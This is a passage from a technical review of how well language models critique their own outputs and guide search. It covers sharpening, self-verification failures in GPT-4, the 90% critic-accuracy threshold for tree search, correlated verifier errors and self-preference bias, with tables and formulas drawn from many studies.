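Greedy decoding starts with A because A is the more likely first token, but it ends with a response whose probability is only 0.15. The most likely response starts with B. If the program draws ten samples and keeps the one with the highest probability, it finds the most likely response 99% of the time.

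This works only if the samples include the favourite. A response with probability p takes an average of 1/p samples to find, so one with a probability of 0.001 takes about a thousand. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only by sampling and scoring responses needs a number of samples proportional to the average of 1/p.

They tested the idea with seven models on six tasks, drawing 50 responses per question and keeping the most likely one. This often beat greedy decoding. Sharpening is also consistent with Xie and colleagues' beam search results, in which the generator's probabilities alone accounted for more than half of the gain from a single search.

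However, sharpening improves accuracy only if the responses that the model rates highly tend to be correct. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied what happens when they aren't. In one of their cases, training rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. If that answer has probability p, a full update changes it to

p′ = p · k / (p · k + 1 − p)

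where k is a number above 1 that depends on the training settings. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 45% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. With k at 3, one update raises the wrong answer to 71% and lowers the right one to 16%. A second update takes them to 88% and 7%.

He and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confident answers. Its most likely answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made it more confident in the answer it already had. With a larger training set, the majority-vote reward at first worked about as well as correct labels, but accuracy later collapsed.

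A written critique can do more than amplify the generator's preferences, because working through a check may lead the model to reject an answer to which it had assigned high probability. Huang and colleagues' definition of sharpening covers this case by counting the critic's verdict as a self-reward. But a definition this broad only describes what selection does, and whether the verdict tracks correctness remains an open question for each model and task.

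### When self-critique failed

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, reject the argument from complexity theory. They argue that if a language model mostly retrieves text that resembles its training data, it isn't running an efficient checking procedure, so it doesn't matter that one exists.

They tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four tasks: the Game of 24, graph colouring with the fewest colours that work, Blocksworld, and Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises Blocksworld with unrelated words. The Game of 24 problems were the same ones that Tree of Thoughts used. GPT-4 proposed a complete answer, critiqued it in a separate call, and tried again with all the earlier attempts and critiques in the prompt. The loop ended when GPT-4 approved an answer or reached a limit of up to 15 rounds.

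In other versions, a sound verifier judged the answers instead. It either named the first error or reported only that the answer was wrong. In the simplest version, the program repeated the original question without feedback until the verifier accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
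| Single answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier, "wrong" only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound verifier, no feedback, 15 samples | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Sound verifier, no feedback, 25 samples | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

Stechly and colleagues describe a collapse in performance under self-critique, but the evidence is mixed. Performance fell sharply in graph colouring. It fell by only two problems in the Game of 24 and four in Mystery Blocksworld, and it rose by 15 points in Blocksworld.

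Their evidence that what a critique says hardly matters is stronger. In three of the tasks, sampling 25 independent answers to the same question worked at least as well as explaining the model's errors to it. The exception was Blocksworld, where the model solved 87% of the problems when told its first error, compared with 60% when told only that it was wrong and 72% with 25 independent samples.

A separate test measured GPT-4's errors as a critic.

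| Task | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% | 87.0% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% | 72.4% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% | 71.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 0.5% | 79.6% |

The error counts behind the two rates in the Blocksworld row imply an accuracy of 82.4%, which doesn't match the overall figure, so either the counts or that figure must be wrong.

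In graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of correct answers and 6.5% of wrong ones, so keeping only the answers it accepted would have lowered accuracy. Its overall accuracy of 72.4% is misleading, because most of the answers were wrong and rejecting every one would have scored 76.4%. GPT-4's written critiques named connections that didn't exist and often missed the real error, so it didn't benefit from colourings being easy to check.

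The Game of 24 result is harder to explain, because a critic that accepts 79% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones should be useful. One reason may be that the critic's test also included easier games. Another may be that the loop discards any answer the critic rejects and shows the generator the critique, which may itself be misleading.

Tree of Thoughts had solved 74% of the same games with GPT-4 as its own critic. It kept five partial states at a time, so one mistaken judgment did less harm. Stechly and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against having a model repeatedly critique and revise whole answers, but weaker evidence against searching over steps.

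The success and error rates come from GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, but the objection to the complexity argument holds for any model, because the existence of an efficient check doesn't prove that a model performs it. Smaller models tested by Song and colleagues failed to check even tiny Sudoku grids. However, the objection doesn't rule out that a model could learn to perform the check, or that a better prompt could make it do so.

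### What newer models can do

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, tested this on Blocksworld with models from October 2024. Their prompt gives the critic the puzzle's rules and tells it to check the plan one action at a time. For each action, the critic looks up the conditions that must hold, checks them, and writes out the resulting arrangement of blocks.

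Self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate from 49.8% to 85.5%, or to 89.3% when the critic took a majority vote of five verdicts. Using a sound verifier in the same loop raised it to 91.5%. On a version of Mystery Blocksworld, self-critique with voting raised the rate from 22.3% to 37.8%, about the same as the 37.3% reached with the sound verifier. On Blocksworld, self-critique also raised GPT-4o's rate from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68.0% to 89.5%, but it didn't help the smaller Gemma 2 27B.

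The most informative result comes from removing parts of the critic's prompt. On 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks, about 56% of Gemini's first plans were correct.

| Critic's prompt | Success after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Full instructions | 79.5% |
| No rules of the puzzle | 74.4% |
| No rules or three-part procedure | 64.0% |
| No rules, procedure or request to check each action | 57.5% |

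Almost all of the improvement disappeared with the shortest prompt, which still asked for step-by-step reasoning. The model and the puzzles were the same, so the benefit depended on making the model carry out the check. This supports Stechly and colleagues' point that the existence of an easy check isn't enough to help, but it undermines their broader pessimism about self-critique.

The comparison with GPT-4 isn't exact. Bohnet and colleagues gave the generator 16 solved examples and wrote the problems in a formal planning language. Their best results also used eight example critiques whose verdicts agreed with a sound verifier, so the prompt contained some outside information. This probably mattered little, since the critic did about as well without the examples on the larger set of problems (79.5% compared with 79.7%).

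Voting raised success here from 79.7% to 84.6% on the same problems, whereas the quick votes in Pandit and colleagues' experiment didn't help. In a fixed procedure, the critic may make different mistakes on different runs. Voting can remove those, but it can't catch a gap in a proof that the critic misses every time.

Pandit and colleagues provide more direct evidence about steps. People graded 1,860 steps in proofs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and each model then judged its own proofs. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. That comparison favours the critic, because rejecting every step of a proof that is 30% correct gives 70% accuracy. Averaging a critic's accuracy on correct steps with its accuracy on wrong steps avoids this problem. By that measure, GPT-5 scored 86.5% across all the proofs, while the older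 Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.3%, barely better than guessing. The weakest critics accepted nearly every step, the opposite of GPT-4's behaviour in graph colouring.

Newer models are also much better at generating solutions to the kinds of problem that Stechly and colleagues studied. In *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 76% of a set of Game of 24 puzzles, OpenAI's o3 solved 54% and DeepSeek-R1 solved 47%. All three did considerably worse on the harder puzzles. In graph colouring, newer reasoning models still make up features of the problem, and *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) traces their mistakes to this.

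The change in planning is larger. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems, some with hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best of three specialised planning programs. GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when every meaningful name was replaced with a random string.

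These results show that the models can plan, but they don't measure self-critique. The older planning tests are no longer much use for measuring it in the strongest models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four planning tasks, including Mystery Blocksworld, without outside help, so even a perfect critic could add only three points. Corrêa and colleagues' problems leave more room for improvement, since Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of them.

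## How accurate must the critic be for search to pay?

A search acts on the critic's judgement at every step, so even a small error rate can ruin a long solution. The acceptable error rate depends on the number of steps, what the search does after a mistake, and how well simpler methods do with the same critic.

### How errors add up along a path

Suppose a solution takes eight steps, the generator proposes one correct step at each state, and the critic accepts a correct step with probability 0.9. If the critic's errors are independent, the search keeps the correct path with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. With an acceptance rate of 0.99, it keeps the path 92% of the time.

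A second correct proposal at each state helps a lot. The critic rejects both with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the search gets through all eight steps 92% of the time even if it continues from only one accepted step. If it can also backtrack to the other one when a branch dies, the chance of finishing with d steps left is

S(d) = 1 − (1 − 0.9 · S(d−1))², with S(0) = 1

which gives 98.8% for eight steps. These figures assume that the critic judges the two proposals independently. If they are two wordings of the same step, it will probably reject both or neither, and the result falls back towards 43%.

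This arithmetic also leaves out the wrong steps that the critic accepts. Suppose one in five proposed steps is correct, and the critic accepts 90% of correct steps and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 proposed steps, it accepts 18 correct ones and 8 wrong ones, so 69% of accepted steps are correct. A program that samples proposals until the critic accepts one, then moves on to the next step, gets all eight steps right 5% of the time.

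In that program, rejecting a correct step mostly wastes time, because the generator can propose it again. Raising the true positive rate to 100% would increase the 5% to only 7%, while lowering the false positive rate to 1% would increase it to 71%. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) similarly distinguishes wrongly rejecting a step, which can leave the system with no answer, from wrongly accepting one, which can lead to a wrong answer. The 5% is somewhat too low, because the calculation counts every wrong step as fatal and models sometimes recover.

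Backtracking also has to go far enough. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* started from partial texts where a small model was about to make an error. Resampling from that point gave a correct completion 33.1% of the time. Deleting the last token before resampling raised this to 36.6%, and deleting the last eight raised it to 79.0%, so the model had often gone wrong several tokens before the visible mistake. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions about the critic's errors, occasional backtracking can keep those errors from accumulating.

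### The 90% threshold

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured the effect of the critic's accuracy by simulating the critic. The simulated critic used the correct answer to compute a true score s between 0 and 1, then returned s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise.

The generator was CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model for writing code. It wrote SQL database queries for 400 questions from the Spider dataset and 300 from the harder Bird dataset, and Python programs for 500 GSM8K problems. Chen, White and colleagues compared three ways to use the critic: choosing the best of five finished programs, revising programs for up to ten rounds, and building programs by tree search, one SQL clause or line of Python at a time.

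Choosing the best of five improved steadily as the critic's accuracy, τ, rose. Tree search did worse than best-of-five and revision when τ was 0.8 or lower, then improved sharply at 0.9 and began to beat them. Revision usually did no better than best-of-five until the critic was perfect.

The way this tree search scored steps may explain part of the threshold. The generator completed the program several times from each step, the critic scored each completion, and the step received the highest score. If all the completions are wrong, the critic has to misjudge only one of them to give the step a top score. With five completions, that would happen 67% of the time at τ = 0.8 and 41% at τ = 0.9. A search that averaged the scores might work with a less accurate critic.

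Chen, White and colleagues report that models struggled to judge partial programs in a preliminary test, so the critic judged only finished programs. This experiment therefore can't show whether a critic of single steps would need more or less than 90% accuracy.

For real models, they defined accuracy as the share of program pairs, one correct and one wrong, in which the correct program gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. If ties count as half, a simulated critic with right-or-wrong scores has a pairwise accuracy of exactly τ, so the two measures are roughly comparable.

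CodeLlama-13B judged each of its own programs by the probability it gave to answering "Yes" when asked whether the program was correct. Its accuracy was 58.2% on Spider, 49.4% on Bird and 62.2% on GSM8K. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on the same benchmarks was 76.5%, 76.2% and 93.8%, which passed the threshold on GSM8K. Chen, White and colleagues considered it too expensive to use in the searches.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The tree searches on GSM8K used only 100 of the 500 problems.

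| Method | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy program, no critic | 62.3 | 16.0 | 39.4 |
| Best of five, CodeLlama as its own critic | 57.5 | 13.3 | 39.7 |
| Tree search, CodeLlama as its own critic | 55.5 | 13.3 | 41.0 |
| Best of five, perfect critic | 71.0 | 27.0 | 64.1 |
| Tree search, perfect critic | 76.2 | 29.3 | 73.0 |

On the SQL questions, using CodeLlama as its own critic was worse than using no critic. Even with a perfect critic, tree search had a statistically significant advantage over best-of-five only on Spider, where the difference was 5.2 points. Tree search was at least 10 to 20 times slower than the other methods in the simulations. With CodeLlama as its own critic, tree search took 296 seconds per question on Bird, compared with 17 for best-of-five.

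Many of CodeLlama's mistakes were easy to prevent by running the queries. In half of a sample of 50 misjudged pairs from Bird, it had preferred a query that would not run. Rejecting such queries and showing the critic the results of the others raised its accuracy to 83.6% on Spider and 79.6% on Bird. Tree search then solved 62.5% of the Spider questions, still slightly behind best-of-five at 65.5%.

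In *When Reasoning Beats Scale*, Anjum (2025) repeated the Spider test using a small, 1.5-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as the critic. Its pairwise accuracy was 51.3%, or 78.5% when a program removed queries that didn't run, both far below 90%. Letting it reason for more than 1,024 tokens made almost no difference. Anjum used the critic only to choose among finished queries, so the experiment doesn't test whether reasoning critics help tree search.

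### A larger generator or a larger critic?

*Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) seems to conflict with this conclusion. It varied the generator and the critic separately and found that the generator mattered more.

They used the Game of 24 and Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle in which the solver works out which of three characters always lie and which always tell the truth. The 8B and 70B models in the table are Meta's Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the 2B model is Google's Gemma. The figures are average success rates in percent.

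| Task | Generator | Single chain of thought | 2B critic | 8B critic | 70B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 8B | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Game of 24 | 70B | 10.4 | 10.8 | 33.4 | 33.8 |
| Knights and Knaves | 8B | 17.7 | not given | 20.5 | 21.3 |
| Knights and Knaves | 70B | 40.4 | not given | 52.0 | 52.0 |

With the 8B critic, switching from the 8B generator to the 70B one raised success on the Game of 24 from 1.3% to 33.4%. Switching the critic from 8B to 70B added less than one percentage point in every case. The 8B generator rarely produced good options for the critic to choose from. It also tended to fail at the final step, combining three equations into one expression, where it often copied an example from the prompt instead.

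Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that models of different sizes judge about equally well. They also tested this with simulated generators that proposed useful steps at a fixed rate. On the Game of 24, critics with 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters led to almost the same success rates. But success rates measure judgement only indirectly, since a search that keeps several states can hide differences between critics. The 2B critic was also clearly too weak, because it removed nearly all the benefit of search for the 70B generator. Models therefore seem to judge about equally well only above some minimum size.

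The two papers are compatible because one varied the critic's accuracy and the other mostly varied its size. When Chen, Wang and colleagues simulated critics of different accuracy, they too found that more accurate critics led to more success with every generator. A larger critic helps only if it is also more accurate. On these puzzles, increasing the critic from 8 to 70 billion parameters apparently changed its accuracy very little, while on GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo was far more accurate than CodeLlama-13B.

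The studies also compared search with different baselines. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested whether it beat a single solution, which is easier than beating the best of five solutions chosen by the same critic. They point out that the 90% threshold came from experiments with only one generator. This objection is fair because the value of a good critic depends on what the generator proposes.

These results also weaken the case for using the extra computation that strict self-feedback requires. On the Game of 24, the 70B model scored only 0.4 points higher when it judged its own steps than when the 8B model judged them. Based on parameter count, the 70B model uses about nine times as much computation per token of judgement.

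### What more search does with an imperfect critic

A larger search gives the generator more chances to find a correct step, but also gives the critic more chances to pick a wrong one. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling as both produced more solutions. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and two kinds of trained critic: a value model, which predicts whether a state will lead to the right answer, and a process reward model.

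With one solution from each method, search had higher coverage than repeated sampling, by more than 20 points in one comparison, but it fell behind as the number of solutions grew. On MATH, a set of competition problems, repeated sampling pulled ahead at only four solutions when the value model was the critic. By 32 solutions, search was about 20 points behind.

The reversal was generally worse on harder problems. The table shows the coverage of search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath. Level 5 is the hardest, and the last column is from a separate experiment that excluded Level 5 problems from training.

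| Critic | Solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times and treated it as good if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches guided by the value model, the generator had produced good partial solutions at some step and the value model had discarded all of them. Every later solution in the beam then builds on a bad one. Solutions sampled separately don't share their early steps, so one bad judgement can't eliminate them all. Width-Limited Tree Search backtracks to try to limit the damage from early pruning.

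Yu and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of finished solutions, but their search generated eight proposals at each step for every path it kept. A search that returned one solution therefore generated roughly eight times as much text as a single sample, which probably explains some of its early lead. Measuring coverage, however, favours repeated sampling, because someone without an answer key still has to choose one of the 32 solutions.

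These critics started from the generator's parameters, but further training with labelled solutions made them separate models, unlike a model prompted to judge its own steps. Pruning should fail in the same way in self-feedback search, because discarding every good state has the same effect whichever model judges the states. The point at which repeated sampling starts to outperform search may differ, however. A prompted model has had no such training on the generator's solutions and may share more of the generator's errors, but it can reason before it gives a verdict.

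In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 23 sets of mathematics problems, with a trained process reward model as the critic. Final answers averaged 72.7% accuracy when the critic chose the best of eight solutions, compared with 71.9% for beam search and 71.2% for Monte Carlo tree search, although both searches generated considerably more tokens. At least one of the eight solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems, so the critic missed some correct answers even when judging finished solutions.

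Cinquin and colleagues also found that the critic's scores were less informative early in a solution. The correlation between a state's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some decline would occur even with a perfect critic, because an early state leaves more to chance. The decline is still a problem for search, which has to discard states long before a solution is complete.

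### How many candidates can a noisy critic handle?

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, offer a formula for how wide a search should be. They assume that one of n candidates is correct, that its true quality is higher than the others' by Δ, and that the critic adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every score. With many wrong candidates, one of them is likely to get a lucky score. The highest wrong score exceeds the true quality of the wrong candidates by about

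σ · √(2 ln(n − 1))

Setting this equal to Δ gives their limit on the useful number of candidates:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is between two and three candidates if Δ equals σ, eight if Δ is twice σ, and 91 if Δ is three times σ. A modest improvement in the critic can therefore make a much wider search worthwhile.

However, the formula only estimates where the best wrong score overtakes the correct one on average, not where search becomes worse than no search. Under the same assumptions, the correct candidate is still more likely to get the top score than any particular wrong one, so choosing the top-scoring candidate always beats choosing at random. For search to do harm, wrong steps must get the top score more often than they would by chance. This could happen if a critic rewards fluent or conventional wording.

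Dalal and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and logic. As the critic for beam search, they used either a trained process reward model or the probability that the generator itself assigned to the text. With the trained critic, the best beam width improved accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points over no search. With the generator's own probabilities, a beam of four changed accuracy by +0.1 points for Qwen, −5.4 for Llama and −3.9 for Mistral. The standard errors for Llama and Mistral were about three points, so the harm is uncertain, but there was no sign of a benefit.

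In the beam search of Xie and colleagues, by contrast, the generator's probabilities alone improved results on GSM8K, perhaps because short lines of Python vary less in wording than ordinary prose does.

### Tests with newer models

These problems persist with better generators. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tried beam search with eight open models on AIME and GPQA Diamond. The accuracy of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, dropped sharply when the beam held more than two states. For GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, wider beams made no difference or lowered accuracy. But the search again ranked states by the probability of their text, so these results are evidence against that score and don't show how the same models would perform if asked to judge their steps.

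Xu and colleagues did ask models for judgements, but beam search and Monte Carlo tree search beat best-of-N by only about two points when Qwen3-14B was its own critic. Their tests with Llama-3.1-8B show more clearly how the value of search depends on the critic. With a trained process reward model as the critic, beam search beat best-of-N by 4.0 points on MATH500 and 5.0 points on OlympiadBench, two large sets of mathematics problems. When Llama judged its own steps, beam search was 0.2 points ahead of best-of-N on MATH500 and 0.5 points behind on OlympiadBench. It was still 2.2 points ahead on average across all four test sets, but most of that gain came from one set of 40 competition problems.

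Xu and colleagues also report that their search backtracked at least once before finding the answer in 59 of its 60 correct AIME 2024 runs and all 51 of its correct AIME 2025 runs. This doesn't show that backtracking was necessary, since the search would often backtrack on problems it could have solved without it. In 19 of these runs, it reached a wrong final answer before finding the right one. That is better evidence of recovery, although best-of-N can also produce a wrong solution before a right one.

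In the most recent study, *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B each choose among up to 128 of its own finished solutions. On programming problems, using one existing pairwise comparison method, GPT-OSS-20B chose only slightly more accurately when the number of solutions increased from 8 to 128. The gap between its accuracy and its coverage grew from about 5 points to 11.

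To see whether more judging would close the gap, they studied pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong. If p is the probability that the wrong solution scores at least as high as the right one, then

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the squared bias, which measures consistent misranking, and the second is the variance, which measures disagreement between repeated judgements. Averaging many judgements removes much of the variance, but if the wrong solution has the higher average score, averaging makes the critic more likely to prefer it. After 20 rounds of judging, bias accounted for 66% to 87% of the ranking error, and Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that it would reach 91% to 99% with unlimited rounds.

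The same limit appeared with a much stronger model. Gemini 3.1 Pro made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a computer. When the model chose among its own attempts, its accuracy levelled off about nine points below its coverage.

Buvanesh and colleagues then used self-judgement to guide a search. Every 2,048 tokens, up to four times, the model compared its partial solutions in groups of four and estimated how likely each was to succeed, rather than whether it was correct so far. The program dropped the lowest-scoring quarter each time.

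With GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems, this search scored 10 points higher than the better of two rival searches, one guided by a small critic trained mainly on mathematics and the other by token probabilities. On AIME 2024, self-judgement did about as well as token probabilities, which require no extra computation. Judging each partial solution three times instead of once improved accuracy by 2 to 6 points across the test sets.

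These results show that a current model's judgements can guide a search well enough to compete with other critics. The comparison left out best-of-N with the same self-critic and budget, so it doesn't establish whether judging partial solutions is better than judging only finished ones.

### What the same computation could buy

Papers often omit that comparison. Wei and colleagues tried to put published tree searches on a common scale of computation and concluded that it was impossible, because many papers don't report how much the critic uses. Buvanesh and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the price of every token the model reads or writes, including those used for judging.

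The right baseline for search depends on whether a program can check the final answer, as it can in the Game of 24. The 70B model that Chen, Wang and colleagues tested solved 10.4% of games with a single chain of thought and 33.8% with Tree of Thoughts, acting as its own critic. Sampling four independent chains and checking them with a program could solve up to about 36%. Even a few more chains would take far less compute than a search that may need more than a hundred judgements.

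Without such a program, the main alternatives to tree search are majority voting and best-of-N with the same critic. In the 296 seconds CodeLlama's tree search took on a Bird question, best-of-N could have generated and judged about 85 queries instead of five. Chen, White and colleagues did not test this larger number, and it probably would not have helped much, because CodeLlama was no better than chance at telling correct Bird queries from wrong ones.

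## What is lost when the critic and the generator are the same model?

A critic that is good in general can still do little for a particular generator, because its value depends on how often it accepts that generator's wrong answers. There is reason to think that models are especially likely to accept their own wrong answers.

### The arithmetic of the loss

Suppose a generator gets 60 out of 100 answers right, and the critic accepts 90% of the right ones. The table shows the results at three false positive rates.

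| False positive rate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 54 | 12 | 82% | 22 points |
| 0.6 | 54 | 24 | 69% | 9 points |
| 0.9 | 54 | 36 | 60% | none |

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the last column the verifier gain. It is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of the generator alone. If p is the generator's accuracy, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

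gain = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR) − p

This rearranges to

gain = p · (1 − p) · (TPR − FPR) / A

where A is the share of all answers that the critic accepts. The gain is zero whenever the two rates are equal, however high they are. It is negative when the critic accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones, as GPT-4 did with graph colourings.

To get the full gain, a program has to keep sampling until the critic accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues tried this with all 144 pairings of 12 models. The formula predicted the improvements better when the generator had up to ten attempts than when it had three.

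The false positive rate in the formula must be measured on this generator's mistakes. Suppose a critic accepts 30% of the wrong answers from a mixture of other models but 60% of those from its own generator. Using the critic then gains 9 points instead of 22, and a test on the mixture would not reveal the problem. In such a case the generator and critic have correlated errors, meaning they err on the same items more often than chance would predict.

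### Asking again, and offering more candidates

Asking an unreliable critic several times helps only if its mistakes vary from one check to the next. Suppose the critic accepts all 60 right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, and the program keeps only the answers that pass every check. If the critic's mistakes are independent across checks, about four wrong answers survive a second check and about one survives a third, so the accuracy of the accepted answers rises from 83% to 94% and then to 98%. If the critic accepts the same 12 wrong answers every time, accuracy stays at 83% however many checks the program runs.

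Real critics probably fall between these extremes. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives each wrong answer its own probability α of passing a check. If the critic never rejects a right answer, the accuracy after k checks is

p / (p + (1 − p) · mₖ)

where mₖ is the average of αᵏ over all the wrong answers. Those that survive the early checks mostly have a high α, so each further check removes a smaller share of them.

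In one of Han's calculations, the generator is right half the time, the critic accepts 30% of wrong answers, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times as many as independent checks would leave. After ten checks, 1.8% are still wrong, about 3,000 times as many. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so these figures illustrate the effect but don't measure it in any real model.

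Extra checks can lower accuracy if the critic also rejects right answers. Suppose it rejects a random third of them at each check, while the same 12 wrong answers always pass. One check leaves 40 right answers and 12 wrong ones, an accuracy of 77%. A second check lowers accuracy to 69%, and a third to 60%, the generator's accuracy before any checks. Taking a majority vote over the verdicts avoids this loss, because a right answer can be rejected a few times and still pass, but the 12 wrong answers also pass.

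Giving the critic more candidates has a similar weakness. If a model treats friction as adding to the force on a sliding block, it may repeat that mistake in different words in all five steps it proposes, and may then accept all five because it makes the same mistake when judging them.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this kind of clustering in programs that check answers by fixed rules. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics problems, and the checker's errors on answers to the same problem had a correlation ρ of 0.53. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the equivalent number of independent answers:

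n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ) = 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

The correlation was close to zero for answers with units of measurement but about 0.69 for answers with square roots. A checker that misreads one square root will probably misread the others too. Xin notes that some of the clustering may only reflect the difficulty of the problems. A language model would also make different errors from a rule-based program, but both tend to misjudge similar candidates in similar ways, so eight candidates give the search far fewer than eight independent chances.

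### Thirty-seven models as critics

Lu and colleagues ran the largest comparison of models as critics of their own and other models' answers. They tested 37 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, common sense, Sudoku, logic problems and matrix multiplication. Each critic saw a problem and an answer, reasoned about them, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". They averaged the results separately for models judging their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families.

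Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from judging answers from other model families. Better problem-solvers were more accurate critics overall, but they were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or models in the same family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Gains were generally larger on mathematical and logical tasks than on factual ones, although the gains from self-judgement were small on every task.

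But these averages compare different sets of answers, which may make self-judgement look worse than it is. When a strong model judges its own work, most of the answers are already right, while many of the other families' answers come from weaker models. A critic with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3 adds 27 points to the accuracy of a generator that is right 40% of the time, but only 6 points if the generator is right 90% of the time. The false positive rates avoid this problem, but they are still hard to compare because weaker models tend to make mistakes that are easier to spot.

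Lu and colleagues tested the link more directly by measuring how similar two models' solutions were. They converted each solution into a vector, a list of numbers representing its content, and averaged the similarity of the two models' vectors across problems. The more similar the models were, the more often the critic accepted wrong answers. The gain clearly fell as similarity rose for pairs from different families, but for pairs from the same family it was too small to show a strong trend. They left out models paired with themselves because each model supplies only one such pair, so extending the trend to self-judgement is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

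Reasoning training improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5 as a solver by 8.2% on average and that of Qwen3 by 35.4%. When the trained models judged their own answers, they rejected fewer right ones but accepted more wrong ones, and they gained less from checking their own work. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because the trained models left fewer mistakes to find. Both models became substantially better at judging answers from other model families, with Qwen3 improving the most.

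Lu and colleagues suggest another explanation, which doesn't require any bias. A reasoning model may already check its work while solving the problem. They found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, compared with 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the mistakes it can recognise, only the ones it missed are left for a second check. This is the selection effect in Han's theory, except that the first check takes place inside the solution.

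The phrases don't show that a check took place or caught anything, so this remains a hypothesis. A useful test would compare the gain from self-judgement with and without long reasoning by the same generator. In Width-Limited Tree Search, where only the critic had thinking turned on, the critic could find mistakes that the generator had never checked for. A search whose generator already thinks at length might gain less from self-judgement.

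### Do models favour their own mistakes?

A fairer test has every critic judge the same wrong answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for questions about medical images, such as whether an X-ray shows a certain disease. They used five datasets and six open models that can read both images and text, each with about 4 to 8 billion parameters.

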